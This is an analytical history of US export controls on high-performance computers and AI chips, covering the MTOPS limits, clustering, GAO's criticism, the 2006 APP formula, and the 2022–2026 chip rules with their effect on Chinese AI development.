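In July 1999 officials looked at machines with four and eight Intel Pentium processors that Intel and its customers expected to have on the market a year later. They set the limit at 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian buyers because they believed that an eight-processor machine was harder to obtain, or to assemble from parts, than a four-processor one. The two limits are close to the one-to-two ratio of the processor counts. By October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration had dropped the separate military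 limit, because better processors, circuit boards and operating systems had made both kinds of machine easy to get anywhere.

The limit of 28,000 shows the method in detail. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. GAO's report of December 2000, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*, sets out what officials expected next:

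1. A processor of 6,100 MTOPS would go on sale in the autumn.
2. A computer with four of these processors would be rated at about 24,000.
3. Computers with eight processors, rated at 26,000, would be widely available in early 2001.
4. The limit should therefore be slightly higher, at 28,000.

Eight processors with a combined rating of 26,000 MTOPS average 3,250 each, so the machines in the third step must have used the slower chips already on sale. Eight of the new 6,100 MTOPS chips would have been rated at somewhat under 48,000, far above the limit. The limit would therefore have become obsolete as soon as a manufacturer put the new chip into an ordinary eight-processor server. Officials raised it to 85,000 five months after announcing it.

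The 2002 increase had a similar cause. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite reports that Intel's Itanium chip, rated at 6,500 MTOPS, prompted it. A popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

The waiting period in the 1998 defence act made the short forecasts even less useful. In August 2000 officials planned for machines due in early 2001, but the new notification level could not take effect until 26 February 2001, and by then the market had reached the level they had forecast.

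John Podesta, Clinton's chief of staff, wanted to replace what he called "ad hoc judgments" by linking the limits to the computers the industry was selling by the hundred thousand. The Defense Department rejected automatic indexing. But officials were already setting the limit every six months from manufacturers' sales forecasts, which was close to indexing, and those manufacturers gained from a higher limit.

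### Clustering

A limit on single machines works only if someone who needs a fast computer has to buy one. With clustering, a buyer can link slower computers instead. A program divides a large problem into parts, gives one part to each computer and combines the results. Each computer keeps its own low rating, so the exporter has no reason to ask for a licence. By simple addition, twenty machines rated at 3,500 MTOPS each, one eighth of the August 2000 limit, total 70,000 MTOPS.

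The 1995 Stanford study left clusters out of its calculations because their networks were too slow, but by 1999 this was no longer a good reason. In May of that year, an expert committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. The July 1999 limit of 12,300 MTOPS was therefore less than a fifth of the level the government's advisers had already reported.

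Lawrence Livermore's analysts explained that building an effective cluster had become much easier in three years. The network added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers, and the software to make them work together was widely available, some of it free on the internet. Programming a cluster was no different from programming most other parallel machines, and universities around the world taught it. The analysts warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre in India, a Tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had publicly listed as a weapons risk, was advertising its own design based on linked workstations.

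Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, agreed that the expertise was available worldwide, including in China and India, but stressed that a cluster is harder to run than to build. A busy laboratory has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between the computers, their discs and long-term storage. Supercomputer manufacturers sold software that did this automatically, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do it by hand, which took a lot of skilled labour. Lawrence Livermore's analysts thought this would be much less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap.

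Clusters were also slower than their ratings suggest. According to the Livermore analysis, the best performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. GAO itself warned that multiplying one machine's rating by the number of machines ignores the time the cluster spends handing out tasks and exchanging results, so its comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 needs some care. A cluster rated at 70,000 that lost two thirds of its power this way would do about as much work as a single machine rated at 23,000, which is below the August 2000 limit but above the civilian limit of 20,000 that it replaced. Clusters had at least caught up with the limit, and the next generation of chips would make them faster with no extra work by their owners.

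Some work still needed a single fast machine, either because the problem did not divide into parts or because a battlefield system could not wait for a cluster. An official in the Defense Department's computing programme proposed controlling machines by how quickly data could move between processor and memory. This would have singled out traditional supercomputers from companies such as Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which together sold about 300 a year. An MTOPS limit could not do this because the formula ignored memory at these speeds. The department was still reviewing the proposal when GAO reported, and gave no further details.

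### No agreed account of the harm

The test that the Stanford researchers proposed in 1995 needed an upper bound, set by the military uses that the limit was meant to protect. By 1999 the administration had stopped looking for one. A White House fact sheet of 1 July 1999 reports that the national security agencies had found military uses across a wide range of speeds and "no definitive line that separates levels of computing power" by their military usefulness. The fact sheet is on the same web page as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment*.

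It may well be true that no level of speed matters more than another. The uses that Goodman and colleagues listed in 1995 ran from 0.8 MTOPS to more than 20,000, and many kinds of simulation become more detailed as computers get faster. If so, there is no natural point at which to stop raising the limit. The president's report to Congress that month conceded that the newly released range included significant military uses, such as designing advanced aircraft, radar, and developing sensors to detect submarines. It argued that those uses would have needed protection if the machines had not been so widely available.

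GAO criticised this reasoning in testimony to a Senate committee in February 2000. It said officials had not clearly explained which security interests the limits protected or how countries of concern could benefit from faster computers. It also could not check the claim that the machines were uncontrollable, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". Officials said they had used definitions from the Stanford studies, but GAO found those too general to use as a test. It agreed that more powerful computers were becoming easier to get.

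GAO's examples show what military work could be done on the computers the limits had released. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, a new American warplane, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and military buyers in Russia and China could now import such machines without a licence. The 1995 study had advised strict control of research uses at or above 20,000 MTOPS, including the design of quieter submarines. Civilian buyers in Tier 3 were about to be allowed to import machines up to that speed without a licence. Seven months later the limit rose above 21,000 MTOPS, the speed of the machine American designers had used for the submarine work.

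The second Stanford study, published by CISAC in 1998, might have filled the gap. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer wrote it for the Commerce and Defense Departments and asked whether the three premises of 1995 still held. They concluded that hardware controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found many uses of military interest, but it had become difficult to find any that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that controls set at an enforceable level of computing power would severely delay.

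When officials at the Bureau of Export Administration released the study, they emphasized its findings on technology. Chips were faster and cheaper, better connections let more manufacturers build fast machines, owners could expand their computers more easily, and networks could combine small ones. Officials also noted that the 1995 forecast for machines of 2,000 MTOPS had proved correct. They gave less attention to the largely unanswered questions of which countries could use fast computers productively and for what. Goodman and his co-authors had put these questions to the national security agencies and received few answers. They doubted that the government was collecting this intelligence systematically.

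Two years later GAO examined how the administration had used the study. By law, the president's August 2000 report on the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS had to address every potential military use at that level. It mentioned 22, while the Stanford study had listed 172 that people ran on machines up to that speed. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which wrote that part of the report, said it lacked the resources for its own review. It had taken its information from only three of the Stanford study's ten categories.

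The figure of 172 makes the omission look somewhat worse than it was. It counts uses that people ran on such machines, and the Stanford researchers warned against assuming that those uses needed them. Many of the 172 also ran on computers that earlier increases had already released. The more relevant group is the 47 that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the new limit opened to civilian buyers. The report did not explain what it would mean for the United States if China or Russia could do any of these things. It asserted that most countries in Tiers 2 and 3 had little experience with such work and were unlikely to divert computers to it. Officials said this claim came from the Stanford study, but its researchers had said they lacked the information to judge.

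The Defense Department replied that its examples were only illustrations, because military uses of computing were "almost ubiquitous" and a great many could run on almost any computer. If so, a full list would not have helped anyone choose a limit. But that is a reason not to limit speed at all, which the department was not proposing.

### What drove the increases

Faster chips account for only about half of the rise in the limit after 1999. The 12,300 MTOPS limit was based on a machine with eight processors, or about 1,540 MTOPS each. The 190,000 limit of 2002 matched a server with 32, or about 5,940 each. The speed of each processor rose by a factor of 3.9 and the number of processors by a factor of four, which together give the fifteenfold increase. If officials had kept to eight processors, the same chips would have put the 2002 limit near 48,000. They instead decided that a 32-processor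 server was ordinary, under a standard of wide availability that nobody had defined.

Clustering affected how officials justified the limits more than where they set them. Officials discussed it in their 2000 reports, but they did not use it to set the limits or mention that clusters had already exceeded them. GAO pointed out that admitting this would have shown that the system was ineffective. The January 2001 rule, issued a month after GAO's report, was the first to cite clusters as a reason for raising the limit. Its limit of 85,000 MTOPS was just above the 70,000 that the laboratories had confirmed, although the notice does not show how officials chose it.

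Foreign supply was the weakest of the reasons, at least as computer companies argued it. They said foreign manufacturers could exceed the American limits by putting several processors in one machine. But GAO found, much as it had in 1998, that American companies provided most of the supply.

Foreign assembly was a more serious problem, and American policy had made it possible. In July 1999 the government raised the limit on exports of general-purpose processors from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS, because manufacturers sold them in huge quantities for personal computers. By February 2000, civilian buyers in China and Russia could import chips of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence, and buyers in some other Tier 3 countries, such as Israel, had no limit. The other main parts of four- and eight-processor computers were mostly uncontrolled too. Once they had released the parts, officials had little reason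 to control the finished machine. They may have had no choice about the chips, since nobody could track small, portable items sold by the million.

The computer industry lobbied for higher limits and won support across party lines. After months of pressure from the industry, Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, joined other Republicans in demanding that Clinton loosen the rules. George W. Bush, then a candidate for president, also supported the industry, as did Christopher Cox, whose committee had just reported on China's use of American computers. But companies had wanted higher limits throughout the 1990s, and the 1996 limits still stayed in force for three and a half years. Political embarrassment over the sales to Russia and China could hold the limits down for a while, and lobbying probably affected when they rose more than how far. The Chinese market was also small. In 2004,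 the only year for which McLoughlin and Fergusson give figures, China bought $780 million of American computers and components, about 3 per cent of such exports.

The limits rose for other reasons, but without an agreed account of the harm, there was almost nothing to hold them down. Each increase came with evidence about what manufacturers were about to sell and almost none about what an adversary would do with it. Better evidence of harm might not have changed the outcome, because if clusters really gave buyers 70,000 MTOPS, a limit of 20,000 would have protected little, however dangerous the uses above it. But that evidence would have shown the government what it was losing and where it needed some other defence. GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it needed against countries that had gained fast computers. The department answered that it already assessed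 threats continuously, but did not specify any that came from computing.

### The end of MTOPS

In December 2000, GAO also criticized MTOPS itself. Government experts and computer companies had told it that the measure was outdated and no longer valid, even for rating a single machine. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and took too little account of how long the processor waited for data from memory, how fast data moved inside the computer, and how the processors were connected. Two machines that did the same work could therefore fall on opposite sides of a limit.

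At a meeting the Defense Department organised in December 1997, officials, companies and academics found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow. At the time, they still thought MTOPS worked for single processors and needed only modest changes for larger systems. The limit was doubling about every 15 months, which made an error of this size less serious. A machine rated at twice its real performance would have been free of the licence requirement a little over a year later than with an accurate rating.

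The replacements also had problems. GAO collected twelve ideas from laboratories, companies and officials but did not test whether any would work. The table below lists some of the ideas.

| Proposal | How it would work | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count processors | Require a licence for machines with, say, eight or more | Experts disagreed about what counts as a processor, and processors differ greatly in speed |
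| Measure power use | Compare watts per MTOPS with the size of the box | Two equally fast machines in different boxes get different scores |
| Use a standard test program | Set the limit by a score on Linpack, a common test for supercomputers | The score changes with the operating system, and designers can work around any chosen test |
| Follow sales | Release a machine after it has sold, say, 100 or 500 units at home | The sales data might be unreliable, and the limit would ignore security |
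| Rate the largest possible configuration | Count every processor the machine could hold, even if the slots are empty | Owners can still link machines or fit later chips |
| Control the networking parts | Restrict the switches and cards that join a cluster | Manufacturers around the world made them cheaply |

Another suggestion was to require licences for machines fast enough to appear on a public list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. This would have revived the relative limit of 1984, with a longer list but the same weakness.

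The Commerce and Defense Departments broadly accepted GAO's criticism of MTOPS but rejected its proposal for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter. When GAO asked for evidence, they showed only that they were looking for a new way to rate single machines. The Energy Department supported the panel.

Two other groups reached similar conclusions within months, and McLoughlin and Fergusson summarise both. In February 2001 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, recommended dropping MTOPS. It thought existing software controls were a more reliable way to keep technology from Tier 3 countries. Most of the officials and company representatives GAO had interviewed doubted that software controls could go much further, because owners already guarded the most sensitive programs and ordinary commercial software was impossible to contain.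 In April the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argued that neither MTOPS "nor any other parameter" adequately measured system performance. It wanted to abolish the remaining export controls on fast computers, and saw the strength of the American computer industry as part of national security.

Just before Clinton left office, the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) announced the sixth revision of the limits since 1993. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Clinton at the same time supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard for them existed. The 1998 act required the president to keep them, so Clinton advised the incoming administration to ask Congress to repeal the act's requirements.

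Those who wanted to keep MTOPS made a more practical case. Every manufacturer and licensing office already knew how to use it, it applied to any type of computer, and the government could raise the limit as technology advanced. They thought an imperfect measure was better than none, and none of GAO's twelve ideas was ready to replace it. This argument is strongest for anyone who thinks the limit still kept some buyers from getting some computers. It doesn't address the position of CSIS, which objected to controlling the machines at all.

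In May 2003 the House of Representatives defeated an amendment to repeal the computer provisions of the 1998 act, 217 to 207. The debate was about whether to keep government review of computer sales. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, opponents of looser controls cited reports that China had used supercomputers to improve its nuclear weapons. The vote also kept MTOPS in the law, because the act set its requirements in that unit.

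Meanwhile the administration had been removing controls on lower-performance hardware. In January 2003 it lifted most controls on general-purpose processors, following a decision by Wassenaar Arrangement members. In December, again following Wassenaar, it raised the threshold for export controls on computers from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Exporters could then ship computers below that threshold without a licence to any country not under embargo or sanctions.

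The Tier 3 limit did not change again before a new measure replaced MTOPS in 2006. At the earlier pace it would have reached about 1.7 million MTOPS by then. One likely reason the limit stayed the same is that it no longer got in the way of ordinary business. In early 1999 a good desktop computer had about two thirds of the power that a Chinese military buyer could import without a licence. In 2004 the fastest common desktops, at about 12,000 MTOPS, had one sixteenth of the power allowed.

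In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace the CTP formula with adjusted peak performance (APP), which measures only floating-point arithmetic on long numbers, in weighted teraflops. Supporters expected a much higher threshold to be easier to enforce because few machines would exceed it. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report the objection that a new unit would replace one measure of relative speed with another and would not change the pace of innovation. Critics added that everyone already knew who owned machines above the threshold, so controls on them were unnecessary.

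## 2006 to 2026: new measures for computers and AI chips

Adjusted peak performance (APP) replaced MTOPS in 2006 and is still in force. Officials have raised the APP limit seven times. In 2022 the government added separate limits, with a different formula, for the chips that train and run AI models.

### What APP counts

By 2004 the old formula, composite theoretical performance (CTP), ranked computers in the wrong order. The Defense and Energy Departments compared it that year with benchmark tests and their own computing needs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained the result in the notice that introduced the new formula. CTP gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, and cheap processors now had special instructions that did a lot of this arithmetic for sound and images. This overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. CTP also arguably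 underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and mattered most for national security work.

The old formula had also become hard to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) notes that some calculations required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and that experts still disagreed about the answer. An advisory committee of industry and government members developed the replacement. The United States and Japan proposed it in 2005, and the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously.

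APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. For each processor:

R = operations per clock cycle × clock frequency

The computer's rating is the weighted sum over its processors, in trillions of operations per second:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Vector machines typically reached close to 90 per cent of their peak speed on the work that concerned the government, while other machines averaged roughly 30 per cent. A vector processor must have at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more numbers, so ordinary processors with shorter vector instructions did not qualify.

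A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is. Unlike CTP, APP therefore cannot rate a codebreaking machine, but this mattered less once codebreakers could use clusters. APP also ignores memory and software, as CTP mostly did, although the guide says that good software can double an application's speed.

### The same processors with two ratings

The guide's two examples are machines built from the same AMD Opteron processor, which runs at 2.6 gigahertz and completes two operations per cycle. One processor core therefore does 5.2 billion operations a second, or 0.0052 trillion. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops (WT).

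The Cray XT3 joined hundreds or thousands of these processors through a network that Cray had designed for the purpose. The formula adds them all up, so a machine with 1,024 of them rates:

1,024 × 0.00156 = 1.597 WT

The limit was 0.75 WT, so this computer needed a licence for export to Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia. An XT3 crossed the limit at 481 processors.

The other machine was an ordinary cluster of servers, each with four Opteron cores, linked by Ethernet, the standard office network. Only one server counts:

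4 × 0.00156 = 0.00624 WT

The rating is the same for two servers or two thousand. A buyer with 256 of these servers would have 1,024 cores, as many as the Cray, but the cluster's rating would be 1/256 of the Cray's and less than a hundredth of the limit. The real difference in performance was far smaller, since Livermore estimated that the best clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built machines.

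Under the guide, exporters did not have to add up the performance of servers joined by Ethernet, or by InfiniBand or Myrinet, two faster networks used in serious clusters. They had to do so only for servers joined by proprietary networks such as those of Silicon Graphics and IBM. The guide calls this consistent with past practice under CTP, so the exemption was not new. But the government had reviewed its controls partly because clusters were spreading, and it chose to concentrate on what it called a "controllable class" of expensive proprietary systems. It set the limit for those systems partly based on what clusters could already do, and the notice cites Chinese clusters on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

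This was a reasonable answer to the problem of the uncontrollable level, since nobody could stop the sale of ordinary servers and network cards. It also meant that from 2006 the limit depended as much on how specialised a computer was as on how powerful it was.

### A higher limit in a new unit

A conversion table from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS beside the new one of 0.75 WT, but for an ordinary server the new limit was much higher. Such a server has a weight of 0.3, so at the new limit it does 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second. If its processors share memory, CTP would count almost all of them at 0.75 of their speed, giving about 1.9 million MTOPS before counting any arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. The limit on such machines therefore rose at least tenfold, which is roughly what four more years of increases at the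 earlier pace would have produced.

APP was still in use in 2026. Applications to export computers must state it, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, and AMD (2026) published APP ratings for its server processors that April. Wikipedia has incorrectly claimed that the government replaced APP in 2007. The confusion may come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Corrections to the Rule That Implemented the New Formula* (2007), which only amended details of the 2006 rule.

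| In force | Limit (WT) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 0.75 | |
| June 2011 | 1.5 | 2.0 times |
| 2012 | 3.0 | 2.0 times |
| August 2014 | 8.0 | 2.7 times |
| September 2016 | 12.5 | 1.6 times |
| September 2017 | 16 | 1.3 times |
| 2018 | 29 | 1.8 times |
| March 2023 | 70 | 2.4 times |

The Wassenaar members agreed to each increase first, and the United States then adopted it in its own rules, which took eighteen months for the 2011 change. Each time, the government also had to send Congress a report and wait sixty days, as the law of November 1997 required, even though that law refers to composite theoretical performance.

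The reasons for the increases were almost entirely commercial or technical. In 2011 the aim was to keep control of leading computers while releasing older ones, according to the Federal Register. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the next increase in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). In 2014 the reason was the spread of processors with four, eight or more cores, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014). Two smaller increases appear in BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) and in WorldECR (2017), a trade journal on export controls. With the 2018 increase, BIS warned that it expected 600 more licence applications a year unless there was another increase in 2019.

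The limit stayed at 29 WT until 2023. By then servers with 32 processors were nearing it, and banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) says the members chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth. If 32-processor servers had only approached the old limit by 2022, the forecast of 600 extra applications was probably too high. Hong Kong's control list, published by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department, also uses 70 WT.

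From April 2006 to March 2023 the limit rose 93-fold, doubling about every 31 months, half as fast as in the MTOPS years. A single AMD EPYC 9965 processor now rates 5.391 WT, seven times the 2006 limit for an entire computer and close to the 6.39 WT of a Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors.

### Refusing named buyers

A limit that did not apply to clusters could not keep China from building supercomputers out of American parts. The government's other tool was the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters may not send specified goods to without a licence. Exporters may need a licence to sell a listed organisation goods that they could sell freely to other buyers in the same country.

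The best-known case involved the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, which had received the diverted Sun server in 1997. It built Tianhe-2 with 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel accelerator chips, and the machine became the world's fastest computer in June 2013. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to supply more chips for the project, and then refused one. In February 2015 the department added the university and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, to the Entity List. It said it believed Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, were being used in nuclear explosive activities.

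Intel was selling the same Xeon processors worldwide, so a speed limit low enough to stop the sale would have covered much of the server trade. The refusal delayed the university's upgrade of Tianhe-2 by about two years, and the upgrade used Chinese-made accelerators in place of Intel's. But in June 2016 another Chinese computer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the rankings with processors designed in China, at nearly three times Tianhe-2's tested speed.

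The refusal is unlikely to have created a competitor, although some people say it did. TaihuLight appeared only sixteen months after the listing, and its designers had already built a large computer with Chinese processors in 2011. The refusal may still have strengthened the case for spending more on domestic chips. It covered only the organisations on the list, so officials had to keep adding more, including seven Chinese supercomputing organisations in April 2021.

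### The first limits on AI chips

Speed limits returned because of AI chips, which mostly do arithmetic that APP does not count. Training a model consists largely of multiplying and adding numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip when it appeared in 2020, did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second but only 9.7 trillion 64-bit ones. A server with eight A100s had an APP of at most 8 × 9.7 × 0.3 = 23 WT, below the limit of 29 WT then in force.

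*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), issued on 7 October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. Its processing performance, meaning trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 had a processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so the limits were just low enough to cover it.

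The rule also required a licence to supply many items for a "supercomputer" in China, which it defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet. A cluster within that space counted in full even if ordinary cables connected it, so the exemption that the 2006 guide had described no longer covered the largest systems.

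The aim had changed too. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the "sliding scale" under which the United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead, and said he wanted as large a lead as possible. During the 1990s officials had raised the limit whenever ordinary products reached it, but a limit that stayed at 4,800 while chips improved would restrict more of them each year.

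### Total processing performance and density

Within weeks, Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links to other chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold them the H800, a similarly altered version of its newer H100. Both chips kept the full processing power of the originals and were legal to sell in China.

In October 2023 the department rewrote the test, dropping the speed of the links and relying on two quantities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) presented the change partly as a simplification, since companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule.

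Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Exporters must use the bit length that gives the highest result, and may not count the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only parts made with advanced manufacturing processes.

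A chip designed or marketed for data centres needs a licence for China if it meets any of these conditions:

1. TPP of at least 4,800.
2. TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92.
3. TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92.
4. TPP of at least 1,600, and density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92.

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the first threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4.

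The density condition is meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. If a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so the second condition would apply. The chip would escape only at a tenth of the original size, with a TPP of 1,583. A buyer would then need ten chips, and ten sets of links, to match one H100. The 1990s limits on single machines had no equivalent condition.

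The formula also reversed a choice officials made in 2006. The table compares how much credit each measure gives one floating-point operation, relative to a 64-bit operation and before any other weighting.

| Length of number | CTP (1991) | APP (2006) | TPP (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

In 2006 officials treated low-precision arithmetic as something that inflated the ratings of cheap chips, but in 2022 it was what they most wanted to control. Both judgments were defensible, because warhead simulations need high-precision arithmetic and language models do not. The change shows how much a measure of general computing power depends on the uses its designers have in mind.

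The controls also depended partly on purpose again, since chips sold for gaming are exempt from the lower thresholds if their TPP is below 4,800. For gaming chips above that level, and for some less powerful data-centre chips, exporters could use a new licence exception that required them to notify the government 25 days before shipping to China. This resembled the notice procedure that Congress had created for computers in 1997. The government also extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries through which chips might reach China. It presumed approval for most buyers in those countries, but refusal for buyers in China and for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated.

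### Chips designed to fit

Manufacturers adapted again. Nvidia developed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip shows how closely a company could design a product to the published thresholds.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
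| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below the third condition's minimum of 2,400, and its density was just under the fourth condition's minimum of 3.2. The RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of 5,285, so Nvidia also made a version for China, the 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The H20 was much weaker than the H100 for training, but its memory was faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. A trained model answers a user's question by producing text one piece at a time, and its speed often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. TPP does not measure memory. Critics of MTOPS had objected to the same omission in the 1990s, but this time a manufacturer could design a product around it.

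The government responded by sending letters to companies. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link speed, needed a licence. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration told Nvidia it would grant licences after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

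### The licensing policy of 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said that he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department turned this into a rule in January 2026. The rules for China in December 2026 rest on that change and on the thresholds of October 2023. (The rescinded rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025 would have covered chip sales worldwide as well as model weights.)

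Under the 2026 rule, the department considers applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal as it did before, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These chips still need a licence. Applications for more powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell B200, still face a presumption of refusal.

To get the easier treatment, an exporter must show that the sale will not leave American customers short, and it may not send China more than half the volume it has sold of the same product in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must have procedures to keep out forbidden users, including people who would use the chips over the internet. The government collects its share through a separate 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they enter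 the United States for testing.

The two limits match existing products, as the 190,000 MTOPS limit matched a particular server in 2002. The H200 has the H100's TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, just inside both limits. Between October 2022 and January 2026, the TPP at which licence applications were normally refused rose from 4,800 to 21,000, doubling about every 18 months. The 1990s increases in the MTOPS limit are not fully comparable, because they removed the need for a licence altogether. But Sullivan had meant the newer limit to stay fixed, and it rose nearly as fast as the MTOPS limit had, even though ordinary computers had not overtaken it.

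### Have the chip rules slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have said that the export controls limited them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. American officials point to China's limited chip production as evidence that the controls worked. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but his figure is far below the 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation that, by Nvidia's count, the four biggest American cloud companies had bought in 2024 alone.

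DeepSeek's work is evidence for both sides. The 2022 rule did not stop it from training its V3 model, released in December 2024, which competed with leading American models. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days on 2,048 H800s. But DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the chips' slowed links, which took a good deal of skilled labour, and they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, to manage communication.

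Critics can fairly call that a failure of the rule. It is weaker evidence against chip controls in general, because the H800 had the full processing power of the H100 and was legal when Nvidia sold it. A strict limit on TPP had been in force for little more than a year when V3 appeared, and Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought earlier. The bureau had defended the haste of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chips.

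Later models are stronger evidence for the critics. Kimi K3 appeared nearly four years after the first chip rule and was among the most capable open-weight models in the world. Better algorithms are part of the reason. Smuggled chips and computers rented abroad also contributed, though nobody knows how much, and American prosecutors have brought several cases over smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese chips have also improved, and Huawei's 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000, about three quarters of the H200's.

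The rules most likely limit how many good chips Chinese companies can get. A company with a few thousand good chips can train a strong model, but it will struggle to run hundreds of experiments at once or serve hundreds of millions of users. That would slow Chinese companies in ways that rankings of their best models do not capture. As with the Soviet computer industry, no one can observe what would have happened without the controls, and export rules are not the only reason that Chinese companies bought fewer American chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, but Beijing was also discouraging purchases at the time.

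### Are chips easier to control than 1990s computers?

AI chips are hard to control by several of the criteria the Stanford researchers used for computers in 1995. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, well under the $500,000 below which the researchers thought buyers became hard to track. Manufacturers sell millions of chips, often through server makers and dealers, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase. Buyers can also link chips together, as they did with workstations.

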